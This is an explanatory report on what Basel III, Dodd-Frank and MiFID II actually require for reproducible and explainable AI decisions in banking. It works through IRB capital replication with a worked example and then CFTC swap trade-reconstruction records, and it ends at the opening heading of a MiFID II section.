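# Reproducible and explainable AI decisions in finance: what Basel III, Dodd-Frank and MiFID II require

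## The rules, the models and what "reproducible" can mean

Banks, brokers and swap dealers use machine learning to grade borrowers, place orders and measure risk. They have to account for the results to supervisors, auditors and customers, sometimes years later. Suppose a bank refuses a personal loan in December 2026, and four years later an examiner from the bank's supervisor picks the file from a sample and asks about it. The examiner may want the record: what the applicant declared, which version of the model scored the application, what the score was, and who, if anyone, looked at it before the bank sent the refusal. Or the examiner may want to know what about this applicant led to the refusal. A more demanding examiner might ask the bank to run the 2026 model on the 2026 application and show that the result is still a refusal.

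A bank may be able to meet one of these requests but not another. A complete file can lack an intelligible reason for the refusal, and a model that still runs is of little use if nobody kept the application. Engineers who write about AI in finance often assume that Basel III, the Dodd-Frank Act and MiFID II already require the second run.

### The three frameworks

Basel III is a set of international standards on how much capital and how many liquid assets banks must hold. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), drew it up after the financial crisis of 2007–09 and completed the main revisions in 2017. The Committee writes for internationally active banks but has no legal power over them, so its standards bind a bank only once a legislature or regulator has put them into national law.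 The EU did this largely through its Capital Requirements Regulation, which covers small banks as well as international ones. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies write their own versions. Each country's supervisor enforces the rules, except that the European Central Bank (ECB) does so for the largest euro-area banks. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, Basel III lets an approved bank use risk estimates from its own models to calculate capital for credit risk. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for such calculations. They also note that Basel III restricted the use of internal models by withdrawing the advanced options for some kinds of risk and setting minimum values for inputs and results.

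The Dodd-Frank Act is a US statute passed in 2010. It changed the supervision of large banks, created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and regulated most of the market in swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments tied to something like an interest rate. Several agencies enforce it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees swap dealers, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees swaps based on individual securities, and the banking agencies and the consumer bureau enforce other parts. Much of what a firm must do under the Act is set out in rules that these agencies wrote later. A borrower's right to know why a lender refused credit comes from an older statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, but Dodd-Frank gave the new bureau the power to write most of the rules under it.

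MiFID II, the EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, dates from 2014 and has applied since January 2018. It covers investment firms, trading venues, and banks when they trade or advise on securities and derivatives. Ordinary loans are outside its scope. Because it is a directive, member states carry it out through national laws, which national authorities such as BaFin in Germany enforce. Detailed EU regulations, many of which the European Securities and Markets Authority drafted, supplement it and apply directly. After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces.

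A large body of guidance surrounds all three. Supervisors issue guidance to describe what they regard as sound practice, and a bank does not break a rule merely by departing from it. In 2021 the US banking agencies wrote into their regulations that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law. Banks follow most of it anyway, because the supervisor that wrote it also examines them and can object to a risky practice on other grounds. Technical authors tend to miss the distinction between guidance and law. *From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Amazon researchers of why financial AI gives varying results, lists three "strict mandates": the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the EU's AI Act, and the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7. The two Acts are binding legislation, but SR 11-7 is a guidance letter from 2011.

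### The systems concerned

The simplest system in use is the scorecard, a table of points for facts such as income or years at the same address. To decide on a credit-card application, the lender adds up the applicant's points and compares the total with a cut-off, which a clerk could do on paper.

Boosted decision trees, which banks use to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, are harder to follow. Training builds a long series of small trees of yes-or-no questions, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left, and the score is the sum of the trees' outputs. A graph neural network starts from connections instead of a single applicant's row of data. In fraud detection, the points of the graph might be accounts and devices, and the links might be transfers between them. The network repeatedly updates its description of each account with information from its neighbours, which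 helps it detect rings of accounts that look harmless individually.

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A bank might use one to answer questions about companies' annual reports. An agent is an LLM-based system that takes a series of steps and calls software tools. In anti-money-laundering work, an agent can gather a customer's transactions, look up documents and draft the report on whatever seems suspicious.

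Most large firms now use at least one of these. The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the survey's 196 respondents use AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators caution that differences between the samples limit the comparison. Among the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% have deployed agents, but only 2% have deployed any with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive jobs such as executing trades or approving customer outcomes. In the euro area, more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026), a speech by Machado, an ECB representative on its Supervisory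 Board.

In 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks about credit scoring and fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that these banks mainly used decision-tree models for both purposes, with neural networks mostly confined to fraud detection. None used generative AI to score credit, which the banks put down to development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness, according to the accompanying ECB slides, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Staff made most credit decisions with the model's support, but small retail loans sometimes went through automatically. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from 13 banks, although the ten that used AI for credit scoring made up about two-thirds of all the large banks reporting such systems in production. The information is also self-reported and more than a year old. Still, the model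 behind a refused loan in Europe is much more likely to be a set of decision trees than a chatbot, so findings about unstable LLM output do not automatically apply to it.

### Determinism, reproducibility and auditability

Zhou and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "reproducible". The strictest is computational determinism, in which the same model always produces bit-for-bit identical output from the same input in the same computing environment. Reproducibility is a weaker standard that requires repeated runs to agree closely enough to support the same decision and the same reasons, though the wording may differ.

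Suppose an LLM summarises the refused application twice. The reason given is debts too high for the applicant's income in one summary, and income too low for the applicant's debts in the other. The system is not deterministic, but on this evidence it is reproducible. If the second summary gives a short credit history as the reason instead, the system also fails the weaker test of reproducibility, even though both summaries recommend refusal.

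Determinism guarantees identical output only if the computing environment stays the same, and a bank may well replace its processors and update its software within four years. A model that gave identical output every day of 2026 might produce a slightly different number on the machines of 2030. That difference could change the decision if the applicant was close to the cut-off.

A decision is auditable if an outsider can later establish how it was made and check it. There are two ways to go back to an old decision. Reconstruction means establishing what happened from stored records, without running the model again. Replay means running the stored model again on the stored inputs and comparing the result with the original. Replay needs reproducibility, because without it the examiner learns little from the comparison. Reconstruction needs good records. Auditors were reconstructing the decisions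 of human loan officers long before banks had models, even though those decisions could not be replayed. Zhou and colleagues write that being able to reconstruct and independently verify a decision after the fact means "presupposing at least reproducibility". That is doubtful, because it treats reconstruction and replay as the same thing.

The same holds for an LLM that picks its words partly at random. If the bank kept the prompt, the documents the model received, the text it produced and the name of the employee who approved the refusal, the examiner can find out what happened in this case. A new run might produce a different result, which would be useful to know about the model but would not change the record of the original run.

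One fair reply is that stored records don't verify a decision by themselves, because they are the bank's own account of events. Replay tests whether the model gives that output for that input, so it can expose an altered log or a file that names the wrong model version. But an examiner can also recalculate the ratio of debt to income from the payslips on file, or compare the refusal with the bank's lending policy or its treatment of similar applicants that month. A hash chain, in which each log entry contains a short digest of the entry before it, makes later tampering visible without rerunning the model. Zhou and colleagues describe such logs, which in their account also hold the model's weights and random seeds so that auditors can rebuild the computing environment. This suggests that by "reconstructed" they already mean something close to replay. Their claim is then almost true by definition,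 but it is too strong as a statement about audits in general.

Reproducibility does not guarantee auditability either. Even if a model is deterministic, an examiner cannot check its decisions if the bank has discarded the inputs or overwritten the model. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops let a model continue learning after deployment, which Singh and colleagues say was meant to keep models stable and auditable. If a model changed with every new loan, the bank could not load the 2026 version in 2030 unless it had saved copies along the way.

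### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability is the extent to which people can learn the reasons for a model's output, while interpretability is the extent to which they can follow its inner workings. A scorecard is both explainable and interpretable. Nobody can follow the whole calculation of several hundred boosted trees in their head, but software can estimate how much each fact about the applicant moved the score, so the model is partly explainable but not interpretable. An LLM can write out reasons for a refusal, but those reasons are also generated output and may not match what produced the answer.

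Official usage is looser. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no commonly agreed definition of explainability and collect several. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD asks whether the people affected can understand how the system reached its outcome. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which a person can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms, which is close to what others call interpretability. So when two authorities ask for an "explainable" model, one may have in mind a letter to a customer and the other a validator's report.

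Machado emphasises who has to understand a model. Decision-makers need to know what drives its output, risk managers need to be able to challenge it, auditors need to review it independently, and senior management has to take responsibility for its use. A bank that cannot explain a model's behaviour in terms that help with decisions "cannot truly control that model", in Machado's words. A supervisor's speech binds no one, but this one is a good indication of what an examiner would ask. At the time of the ECB's workshops, banks had no shared understanding of explainability. Most said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, while some could name the main risk drivers but not trace the decision process.

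A system can also be explainable or reproducible without being both. A lottery is easy to explain, but no one expects a second draw to produce the same winner. A large neural network with frozen weights may return the same score every time it receives the same input, even though its owners struggle to explain why.

### The claim about the law

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), a paper by two IBM employees, states most plainly the claim that financial regulation requires reproducible AI decisions. The paper measures how often LLMs give the same output when a financial task is repeated. It says that Basel III, Dodd-Frank and MiFID II "mandate explainable and consistent decision-making for credit, trading, and risk management", and that AI-driven decisions "must be reproducible months or years later for regulatory examination". A few pages later, it says that regulators "demand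 proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs", which is a stricter standard than consistent decisions because the text itself must match.

Their references do not help a reader check any of this, because they cite the whole Dodd-Frank Act, the whole MiFID II directive and the Basel Framework website, without an article or paragraph for any of the three. *SHARC* (2026), a paper on machine-learning models for bank capital, says regulators require risk estimates that a non-technical supervisor can break down into their underlying drivers. It also cites Dodd-Frank as a whole, alongside a Basel Committee document. Zhou and colleagues start from a different list of rules but similarly conclude that a system cannot satisfy audit requirements, however accurate it is, unless it can show reproducible outputs under controlled conditions. Yet they also observe that the EU's AI Act leaves it to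 standards bodies to define how much variation is acceptable, which is in tension with so firm a conclusion.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which pointed out in 2024 that no one can critically assess AI results that they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. That is a reason for a supervisor to want reproducibility, but it does not establish that Basel III, Dodd-Frank or MiFID II requires it.

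This difference affects which model a bank can use. Khatchadourian and Franco label the largest LLM they tested "non-compliant" because it seldom repeated its output exactly, and they recommend much smaller models for all regulated tasks. If the rules require identical output, a bank has to give up the larger model or make it deterministic. If they require a faithful record and a defensible reason, the bank might keep the larger model and store its output.

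The word "consistent" also has more than one meaning here. It can mean that a model gives the same output each time it runs, that a bank treats similar applicants alike, or that it applies one method across its branches and from year to year. Khatchadourian and Franco mix these meanings when they say that a bank must show that identical customer profiles produce identical decisions. A deterministic model can accept one applicant and refuse another who earns a pound less, while a model with a little randomness can treat similar applicants quite evenly on the whole. Rerunning an old application tests only the first kind of consistency, so it matters which kind a rule requires.

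## Basel III: replicating a borrower's rating in a capital model

Under the Basel rules, a bank that calculates capital with its own credit models must write down its rating criteria in enough detail for an auditor or supervisor to "replicate" the grade it gave a borrower. Engineers who say that Basel III requires reproducible results can cite this rule, although Khatchadourian and Franco do not. How much the rule requires depends on what a grade is and how the bank uses it.

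### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

Under the IRB approach a bank sorts its borrowers into grades. Each grade has one probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower defaults within one year. The bank puts the PD into a formula that it cannot change, along with the share of the loan it would lose in a default (loss given default, or LGD), the amount outstanding at that point and the loan's remaining maturity in years, M. Chapter CRE31 of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* gives the formula. For a loan to a company, the capital K per euro lent is

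$$K = LGD \times \left[ N\left(\frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\,G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right) - PD \right] \times m$$

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The N term converts the PD of an ordinary year into the default rate of a year so bad that it should come once in a thousand. Subtracting the PD takes out the losses that the bank should expect anyway, which the rules treat separately. R measures how strongly companies' fortunes move together, and m adjusts for maturity:

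$$R = 0.24 - 0.12\,(1 - e^{-50\,PD}), \qquad m = \frac{1 + (M - 2.5)\,b}{1 - 1.5\,b}, \qquad b = (0.11852 - 0.05478 \ln PD)^2$$

(The official formula for R also has a divisor that is so close to one that it makes no practical difference.)

A bank has lent a manufacturer €10 million, unsecured, with 2.5 years left to run. The manufacturer is too large for the discount that Basel gives small firms. If the bank estimates only the PD, Basel fixes the LGD at 40%. If the manufacturer is in a grade with a PD of 1%, the default rate in the very bad year is 14.0%. Subtracting the 1% PD, then multiplying by the 40% LGD and a maturity factor of 1.26, gives capital of 6.6% of the loan, or about €656,000. In a grade with a PD of 2%, the bad-year rate is 19.0% and the capital is about €817,000. Banks hold buffers on top of these minimum amounts.

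So if the borrower's rating drops one step, the bank must hold about €160,000 more capital against the same loan, which gives it a reason to prefer generous grades. This is the main reason a bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use its own estimates. In June 2024 the large euro-area banks used internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted amounts for credit risk, according to an ECB press release (2025). Risk-weighted amounts are loans and other positions scaled by their riskiness, and a bank must hold capital of at least 8% of the total. The ECB first wrote its guide to internal models as part of a review meant to reduce unwarranted differences between banks' results.

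Basel III also sets an output floor, which applies however good the model is. Once countries have fully phased it in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give. The standard weight for a company without a credit rating is usually 100%, so a bank that made only loans like this one would have to count each €10 million as at least €7.25 million. The floor would not change the result at a PD of 1%, where the formula gives €8.2 million, but at a PD of 0.5% it would raise the formula's €6.2 million to €7.25 million.

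### The conditions in chapter CRE36

Chapter CRE36 of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets the conditions for approval. The current version took effect in January 2023, but the sentence on replication goes back to Basel II, published in 2004. The chapter is deliberately general, and in paragraph 36.4 the Committee says it does not intend to dictate the operational details of banks' risk management.

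Under paragraph 36.25, a bank's rating definitions and criteria must be "plausible and intuitive" and must separate good risks from bad. Staff should be able to use them to give similar borrowers the same grade, whichever department or country they work in. Third parties such as internal auditors and supervisors must be able to understand the ratings, replicate them and judge whether they are appropriate. The replication requirement applies to the grade and doesn't call for identical output, so two calculations that give 1.21% and 1.22% would satisfy it if both fall in the same grade.

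However, a model with random output could lead a bank to break paragraph 36.12, which requires it, with narrow exceptions, to give a company the same borrower grade on all its loans. This might happen if the bank ran the model again for each loan. Scoring the company once and storing the grade would avoid the problem.

Paragraph 36.33 allows a statistical model to be the main basis of a rating, but the bank must satisfy its supervisor that the model predicts well. The inputs must form a reasonable set of predictors, the data used to build the model must represent the bank's actual borrowers, and the model must be accurate on average with no known material biases. The bank needs procedures for human review of the model's ratings and written guidance on how to combine staff judgement with them. It must also validate the model regularly, which includes monitoring its stability and comparing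 its output with what borrowers later did.

CRE36 offers little support for the claim that lenders must prove their models free of discrimination against disadvantaged groups. The "biases" in 36.33 are errors in the estimate of risk, and 36.17 gives age and occupation as examples of characteristics that a bank should consider when it groups retail loans. Technical authors sometimes overstate these conditions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review of credit-scoring methods, lists the recent Basel revisions among the rules that require such proof.

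Under 36.34, a bank must document its reasons for choosing its rating criteria and keep a history of major changes, so that a supervisor can identify what has changed since the last review. For a statistical model, 36.36 also requires a detailed outline of the theory, assumptions, mathematical or empirical basis and data sources. The documentation must also set out a rigorous process for validating the model on borrowers and periods outside the development data, and describe any circumstances in which the model works badly. Buying a model from a vendor doesn't exempt a bank from these requirements. If the vendor refuses to reveal how a proprietary model works, 36.37 makes the vendor and the bank responsible for satisfying the supervisor.

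The rules on data are more relevant to the examiner's question about an old decision. For companies, governments and banks, paragraph 36.46 requires a history of every rating since the borrower's first internal grade, including the date, the method, the key data, and the person or model responsible. The bank must therefore make it possible to reconstruct a rating, but a well-kept database would satisfy this requirement even if nobody could still run the retired model. Under paragraph 36.45, the bank should also store data detailed enough to sort past borrowers into new grades if it later adopts a finer rating system. Doing so would not replay the original decision, because the old data would go through a new model.

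Finally, 36.60 contains what bankers call the use test. Internal ratings must play an essential role in approving credit, managing risk and allocating capital within the bank, and a rating system that exists only to produce capital figures is unacceptable. A bank may use different estimates for different purposes, such as a five-year default estimate to price a five-year loan, as long as it documents the differences and can justify them to the supervisor. Because of the use test, the model behind the capital figure often influences the lending decision too, so rules written to protect borrowers can affect the model.

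Under 36.8, a bank that falls short of these conditions must either present a plan to return to compliance in a timely way or show that the effect is immaterial. It does not automatically lose its approval, but the supervisor considers whether it should hold extra capital in the meantime.

### EU law and the ECB's guide

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation makes these conditions binding law, with some differences. Article 171 requires banks to document the rating process so that third parties can replicate the assignment of loans to grades. Article 179 requires the risk estimates themselves to be plausible and intuitive, whereas the Committee applies that phrase in 36.25 to rating definitions and criteria. Sensible written criteria are therefore not enough in the EU if the resulting estimates look odd. Article 172 requires a bank to document every override, meaning every case in which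 staff replace the model's rating or alter its inputs.

More detailed regulations support this. Delegated Regulation 2022/439, which sets out how supervisors must assess IRB systems, specifies what a bank's register of rating systems must contain and distinguishes overrides of a model's inputs from overrides of its output. Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sets out which model changes need new approval. A significant change in how borrowers are ranked or distributed across grades counts as material, and a bank may not split a material change into several smaller ones to avoid approval.

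In July 2025 the ECB (2025) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The section covers techniques with many parameters that can represent highly non-linear relationships, but not linear or logistic regression. A June 2026 update removed the guide's material on credit conversion factors, which estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw. The update kept the machine-learning section, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a technical note by the consultancy Management Solutions.

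The guide goes further than CRE36 on replication. For every internal model, the ECB wants documentation that would let a qualified third party replicate the model's development as well as its implementation. For machine learning, it asks banks to record the parameters and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the number of branches in a tree). If training involves random numbers, the bank should store the seeds, the starting values from which a computer generates them. In some cases it should also store the exact order of the training data, which affects the outcome of methods such as boosting and random forests. The ECB considers it best practice to have IT systems that track model versions and let the bank "replicate and verify the decisions" its models made.

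These paragraphs support the engineers' claim better than anything else derived from Basel III. But the ECB sets no tolerance for the comparison and does not ask for bit-for-bit identity. It also assumes that training is partly random, since it tells validators to assess how stable a model's results are given "the randomness of the training process". The guide is not binding, as the ECB (2026) stressed in a press release on the June update. A bank can depart from a best practice if it complies with the underlying regulation in another way.

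The ECB generally expects a bank to treat a switch from a mostly traditional model to a mostly machine-learning one as a material change. If a model updates itself, the bank should justify that design, watch for small updates that add up to a material change, and prevent any material change from taking effect automatically. The bank should also justify a model's complexity, for example by its better performance, and the use of a large number of inputs.

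The ECB expects banks to use explanation tools when the link between a model's inputs and output is not straightforward. The tools should measure how much each input matters across all predictions and how much the key inputs contributed to each prediction. Validators should examine the tools at least once a year. Staff should consult the tools before overriding a rating. The ECB regards a large number of overrides as a strong sign that the model's design may be flawed.

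### Grading one company twice

Suppose the bank has an approved model made of 400 boosted trees. It puts companies scoring from 0.7% up to 1.4% in grade 5, which has a PD of 1%, and those scoring from 1.4% up to 2.8% in grade 6, which has a PD of 2%. Under 36.63, each grade's PD is a long-run average of the yearly default rates of companies in that grade, so a company's score affects its PD only by determining its grade.

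The manufacturer applies for its €10 million loan. The model adds the outputs of its 400 trees to a constant and gets −4.27. This is the logarithm of the odds of default and corresponds to a score of 1.38%. The company goes into grade 5, and the bank must hold €656,000 of capital against the loan.

To reach the same grade, an auditor needs:

- the company's accounts and other inputs as they stood on the rating date, before any later corrections, and the rules for filling in missing figures and calculating ratios
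- all 400 trees, with their thresholds and output values, and the version of the software that ran them
- the table that converted scores into grades at the time
- the record of any override, with the reasons and the name of whoever approved it.

The random seed isn't on the list because the trained trees are fixed and adding up their outputs involves no random draws. Changing computers would matter only for a company almost exactly at 1.4%.

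Written criteria would be enough to reproduce a grade from a scorecard, but nobody could work out a grade from a readable description of 400 trees. A bank that uses such a model can hardly comply with 36.25 or Article 171 unless it keeps the model in a form that someone can run. The engineers are largely right on this point, even though the rule was written with much simpler systems in mind.

The seed matters if the auditor wants to train the model again. Boosting software often builds each tree from a random sample of the companies and of the facts about them. With a new seed, a tree that used to separate companies by their interest payments might first separate them by cash. The next tree then has slightly different errors to correct, and so on through the series. The two models may be equally accurate across all borrowers and still give this one different scores. If the manufacturer's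 total comes to −4.23 instead of −4.27, its score is 1.43%. That puts it in grade 6, and the same loan now needs €817,000 of capital.

A company that scored 1.0% would almost certainly have stayed in grade 5, because a small change in score can move a borrower to another grade only near the edge of a band. After retraining, a bank learns more from counting the borrowers that changed grade than from comparing the two models' average accuracy. In the EU, that count also affects whether the bank needs new approval.

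If the bank has lost the seed but kept the trees, the auditor can still replicate the manufacturer's grade. The bank's account of how it built the model is weaker, however, because it is harder to show that the approved trees came from the documented data and procedure.

### Machine learning in capital models so far

There is little public information about which machine-learning models supervisors have approved for calculating capital. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for EU banks, opened a consultation with its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021). According to its follow-up report, *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023), banks use these techniques selectively. Some use them in the core steps of building a model. Others use them to value collateral or for challenger models, which validators build to test the official model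 and which do not set capital. Only the first of these uses would put a machine-learning score directly behind a borrower's grade.

Intesa Sanpaolo, the Italian bank that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention, is the clearest named example of a bank that has used machine learning to calculate capital. This example contradicts the claim in *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) that nobody has ever used state-of-the-art machine-learning models for credit scoring in an environment as heavily regulated as a bank. The popularity of decision trees in the ECB's workshops is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a bank can use a model to help decide on loans without approval to calculate capital with it.

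The EBA's follow-up report groups the difficulties into four categories: overfitting (when a model learns chance patterns in its training data), staff skills, explainability, and how to classify model changes. The ECB's guide, published two years later, covers all four.

### What counts as intuitive

Suppose the trees assign a higher default risk to manufacturers with unusually large cash holdings than to those with moderate ones. A validator might call this counterintuitive, since cash helps a company pay its debts. An experienced lender might reply that companies hoard cash when they expect trouble. The pattern may be real and improve the predictions, but whether it is "intuitive" depends on whom the bank asks and how plausible an explanation they can give. People can also easily invent an explanation for a pattern that is only noise.

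Banks have argued that supervisors worry too much about the method. GBIC, the joint committee of the German banking industry, told the EBA that machine-learning algorithms and their data are not inherently more complex than traditional ones, and that everything depends on the application. Another submission, *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, argues that banks can explain the results much as they would those of a traditional model, by describing the factors involved. It also concedes that firms often prefer a simpler, more intuitive approach because they want to understand what they are using.

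*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* reports that a boosted-tree model clearly outperformed a scoring model that a bank used for car-loan applicants. It then uses Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, to argue that such models are less of a black box than regulators think. The comparison is useful evidence about accuracy, although it covers only one bank and one type of loan. The paper is less convincing about whether a model's results are intuitive, because Shapley values could show that high cash holdings raised the manufacturer's score by a certain amount, but not whether that makes economic sense.

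The Capital Requirements Regulation requires both predictive power and plausible estimates, so a more accurate model still has to meet the plausibility test in Article 179. The ECB accepts explanation tools as support for plausibility when a relationship is not straightforward, and it expects banks to consult business experts about the economic rationale. A bank might therefore be able to justify the cash pattern if lenders recognise it and it also appears in data from other years. It could instead constrain the trees during training so that more cash never raises the estimated risk, though this might make the model less accurate.

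That loss may be small. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* cites several studies in which directly readable models, including some kinds of decision tree, lose little or no accuracy. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes PD models with fewer inputs to meet both practical needs and supervisors' expectations. If results like these hold for a bank's own borrowers, the bank will find it hard to justify the more complex model to the ECB. The dispute matters most for portfolios where the complex model performs much better, and the rules don't specify how intuitive a model must be in those cases.

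### Market-risk models

Models that estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading positions are tested differently, through backtesting and profit-and-loss attribution. In backtesting, the bank compares each day's profit or loss with a threshold that losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over a year of about 250 trading days there should be two or three breaches, and under the latest Basel standard a trading desk with more than 12 has to stop using its model for capital. Profit-and-loss attribution compares the daily results from the bank's main pricing systems with those that the risk model produces for the same positions. Neither test repeats an old calculation, so a model that relies on random simulation can pass both even if its estimate moves slightly between runs, and a deterministic model can fail. *SHARC* nevertheless describes the documentation and transparency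 rules as a barrier to Gaussian process regression, a flexible statistical method, regardless of how well it predicts. The ECB considers its principles on complexity and explainability relevant to market risk too, but under those principles banks may still use a complex model and are expected to justify and explain it.

### The United States

US regulators plan to keep internal models for market risk and abandon them for credit risk. The country adopted the earlier parts of Basel III in 2013 but has not completed the final phase. The largest US banks now calculate their capital twice, once with standard weights and once with internal models, and must use the more binding result, according to *Capital Recalibration* by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies proposed replacing this with a single calculation. Under the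 proposal, standardised methods would replace the approaches that rely on banks' internal models, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026).

The agencies had not adopted the rule by the start of December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026). If the final version follows the proposal, a US bank's PD model will no longer determine its capital for credit risk, and the Basel conditions on replicating grades will lose their main purpose there. The bank may well keep using the model to approve and price loans, under other rules and US guidance on model risk. Bautzer and Wilkes noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the proposal set no compliance deadline, so it is unclear how soon the change would come.

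## Dodd-Frank and MiFID II: reconstructing trades made by algorithms

Dodd-Frank requires swap dealers to keep a complete audit trail for reconstructing each trade. MiFID II and its accompanying regulations require much the same of investment firms in the EU. Both sets of rules are far more detailed than Basel's about what a firm must record, but neither requires a firm to rerun its trading algorithm.

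A single order can fall under both Dodd-Frank and MiFID II. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt has registered with the CFTC as a swap dealer because it trades with American counterparties. On 1 December 2026 one of its traders wants to pay a fixed interest rate on €100 million for ten years and receive a floating rate. The trader gives the order to an execution algorithm with a noon deadline. The algorithm uses a machine-learning model's predictions of how rates will move over the next few minutes to choose when to trade, how much at a time and with whom. At 10:32 UTC it requests quotes for €10 million from three dealers on an EU trading venue. They offer 2.74%, 2.73% and 2.75%, and it accepts 2.73% from a bank in New York.

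Five minutes later the best quote on the venue is 2.70%. By waiting, the Frankfurt bank would have saved €3,000 a year, or about €30,000 over the life of the swap. A supervisor may want to know what the bank traded, when, and which algorithm placed the order, and may also ask why the algorithm didn't wait. (The CFTC lets foreign dealers meet some of its requirements by following comparable rules at home, but suppose that the US rules apply here in full.)

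### The US record of a swap

The CFTC wrote the detailed rules in 2012. Their current text is in eCFR's *Reporting, Recordkeeping, and Daily Trading Records Requirements for Swap Dealers* (2012), part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Section 23.201 requires a dealer to keep "full, complete, and systematic records" of all its swaps activities, along with "all pertinent data and memoranda". The records must include every order, including unfilled and cancelled ones, and link each position to the trades that created it. The dealer must also keep business records, such as board minutes, audit and risk reports, job descriptions and complaints.

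Section 23.202 covers individual trades in chronological order. For the period before execution, the dealer must record the communications about quotes, instructions and prices that led to the swap, whether by telephone, email or chat. It must also keep reliable data on when the trade began and record the time of every quotation to the nearest minute. The Frankfurt bank must therefore keep all three quotes, including the two it turned down.

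At execution, the dealer records all the terms of the swap, its price and fees, the product, the counterparty, a unique transaction identifier, the time (again to the nearest minute) and "any other information relevant to the swap". Afterwards the dealer must record whatever happens to the contract, including confirmation, amendment, central clearing and any dispute about its value. It must also keep ledgers of its daily calculations of each swap's value, its exposure to each counterparty and the margin due. If the Frankfurt bank uses another model to value the swap, that model's results will enter the ledger every day until 2036.

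The CFTC uses the phrase "trade reconstruction" several times in these rules without defining it, but the context makes its meaning fairly clear. The dealer must keep all the information needed for a "comprehensive and accurate" reconstruction, the timing data must be good enough for one, and staff must be able to search the records by transaction and counterparty. An investigator could put the Frankfurt bank's records in order and see that it asked for three quotes and took the lowest. If the times were recorded only to the nearest minute, the investigator might not be able to tell which quote arrived first.

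The bank's prediction of where rates were heading is arguably "pertinent data" or "information relevant to the swap", since it helped determine when the bank traded. This is the best argument in the US text for a duty to store what a trading model produced, and a cautious compliance officer might well accept it. But the CFTC's examples are orders, contracts, confirmations, messages and invoices. The rule on pre-trade communications lists telephones, voicemail and chat rooms, and a number passed between two parts of one program is hard to call a communication. Even on the broadest reading, the bank would only have to store the prediction, not be able to reproduce it.

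The CFTC's general records rule, section 1.31, contains a similar phrase. The records a firm must keep include stored data that describe how and when an electronic record was created or changed (eCFR, *Regulatory records; retention and production*). If the bank's software already logs which version of the algorithm filled in a trade ticket, that log probably counts. However, the definition covers only data that the firm has produced and stored, so it doesn't oblige the bank to start such a log. When the CFTC modernised section 1.31, it explained that the section sets how firms must keep records, including their form, while other rules determine which records they must keep (Federal Register, 2017).

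In 2015 the CFTC proposed going further with Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required firms that traded by algorithm on US futures exchanges to keep copies of their source code and of changes to it. Firms objected strongly, above all to giving the agency access to their code. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. The episode suggests that the agency did not think its ordinary record rules already made firms preserve their algorithms. A separate risk management rule requires swap dealers to have policies for supervising, testing and inspecting their trading programs.

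### How quickly, and for how long

The CFTC's rules require a firm to produce electronic records "promptly", in whatever reasonable form the agency asks for, but set no 72-hour deadline for reconstructing a trade. Section 23.203 gives dealers whose main office is outside the United States 72 hours to deliver requested records to a place in the country. The Frankfurt bank therefore has 72 hours to deliver its records, but it does not have to deliver a finished analysis of the trade. Compliance literature often applies the deadline to the reconstruction itself. A white paper at Compliance Week, for example, describes a requirement for dealers to produce a complete, time-sequenced reconstruction of a swap trade within 72 hours of a request.

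The bank must keep most records of a swap for the life of the contract and another five years, so it must keep the terms of this one until December 2041. It must keep written records from before the trade, including the three quotes, for five years from their creation, until December 2031, and recordings of telephone calls for one year. Electronic records must stay readily accessible throughout these periods, and the bank needs controls that ensure they are authentic and reliable.

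When the swap matures in 2036, the bank may therefore still have every payment on file but no record of the offers it compared. It is allowed to discard the records most relevant to the choice of price before any others.

### MiFID II's rules on records and algorithms

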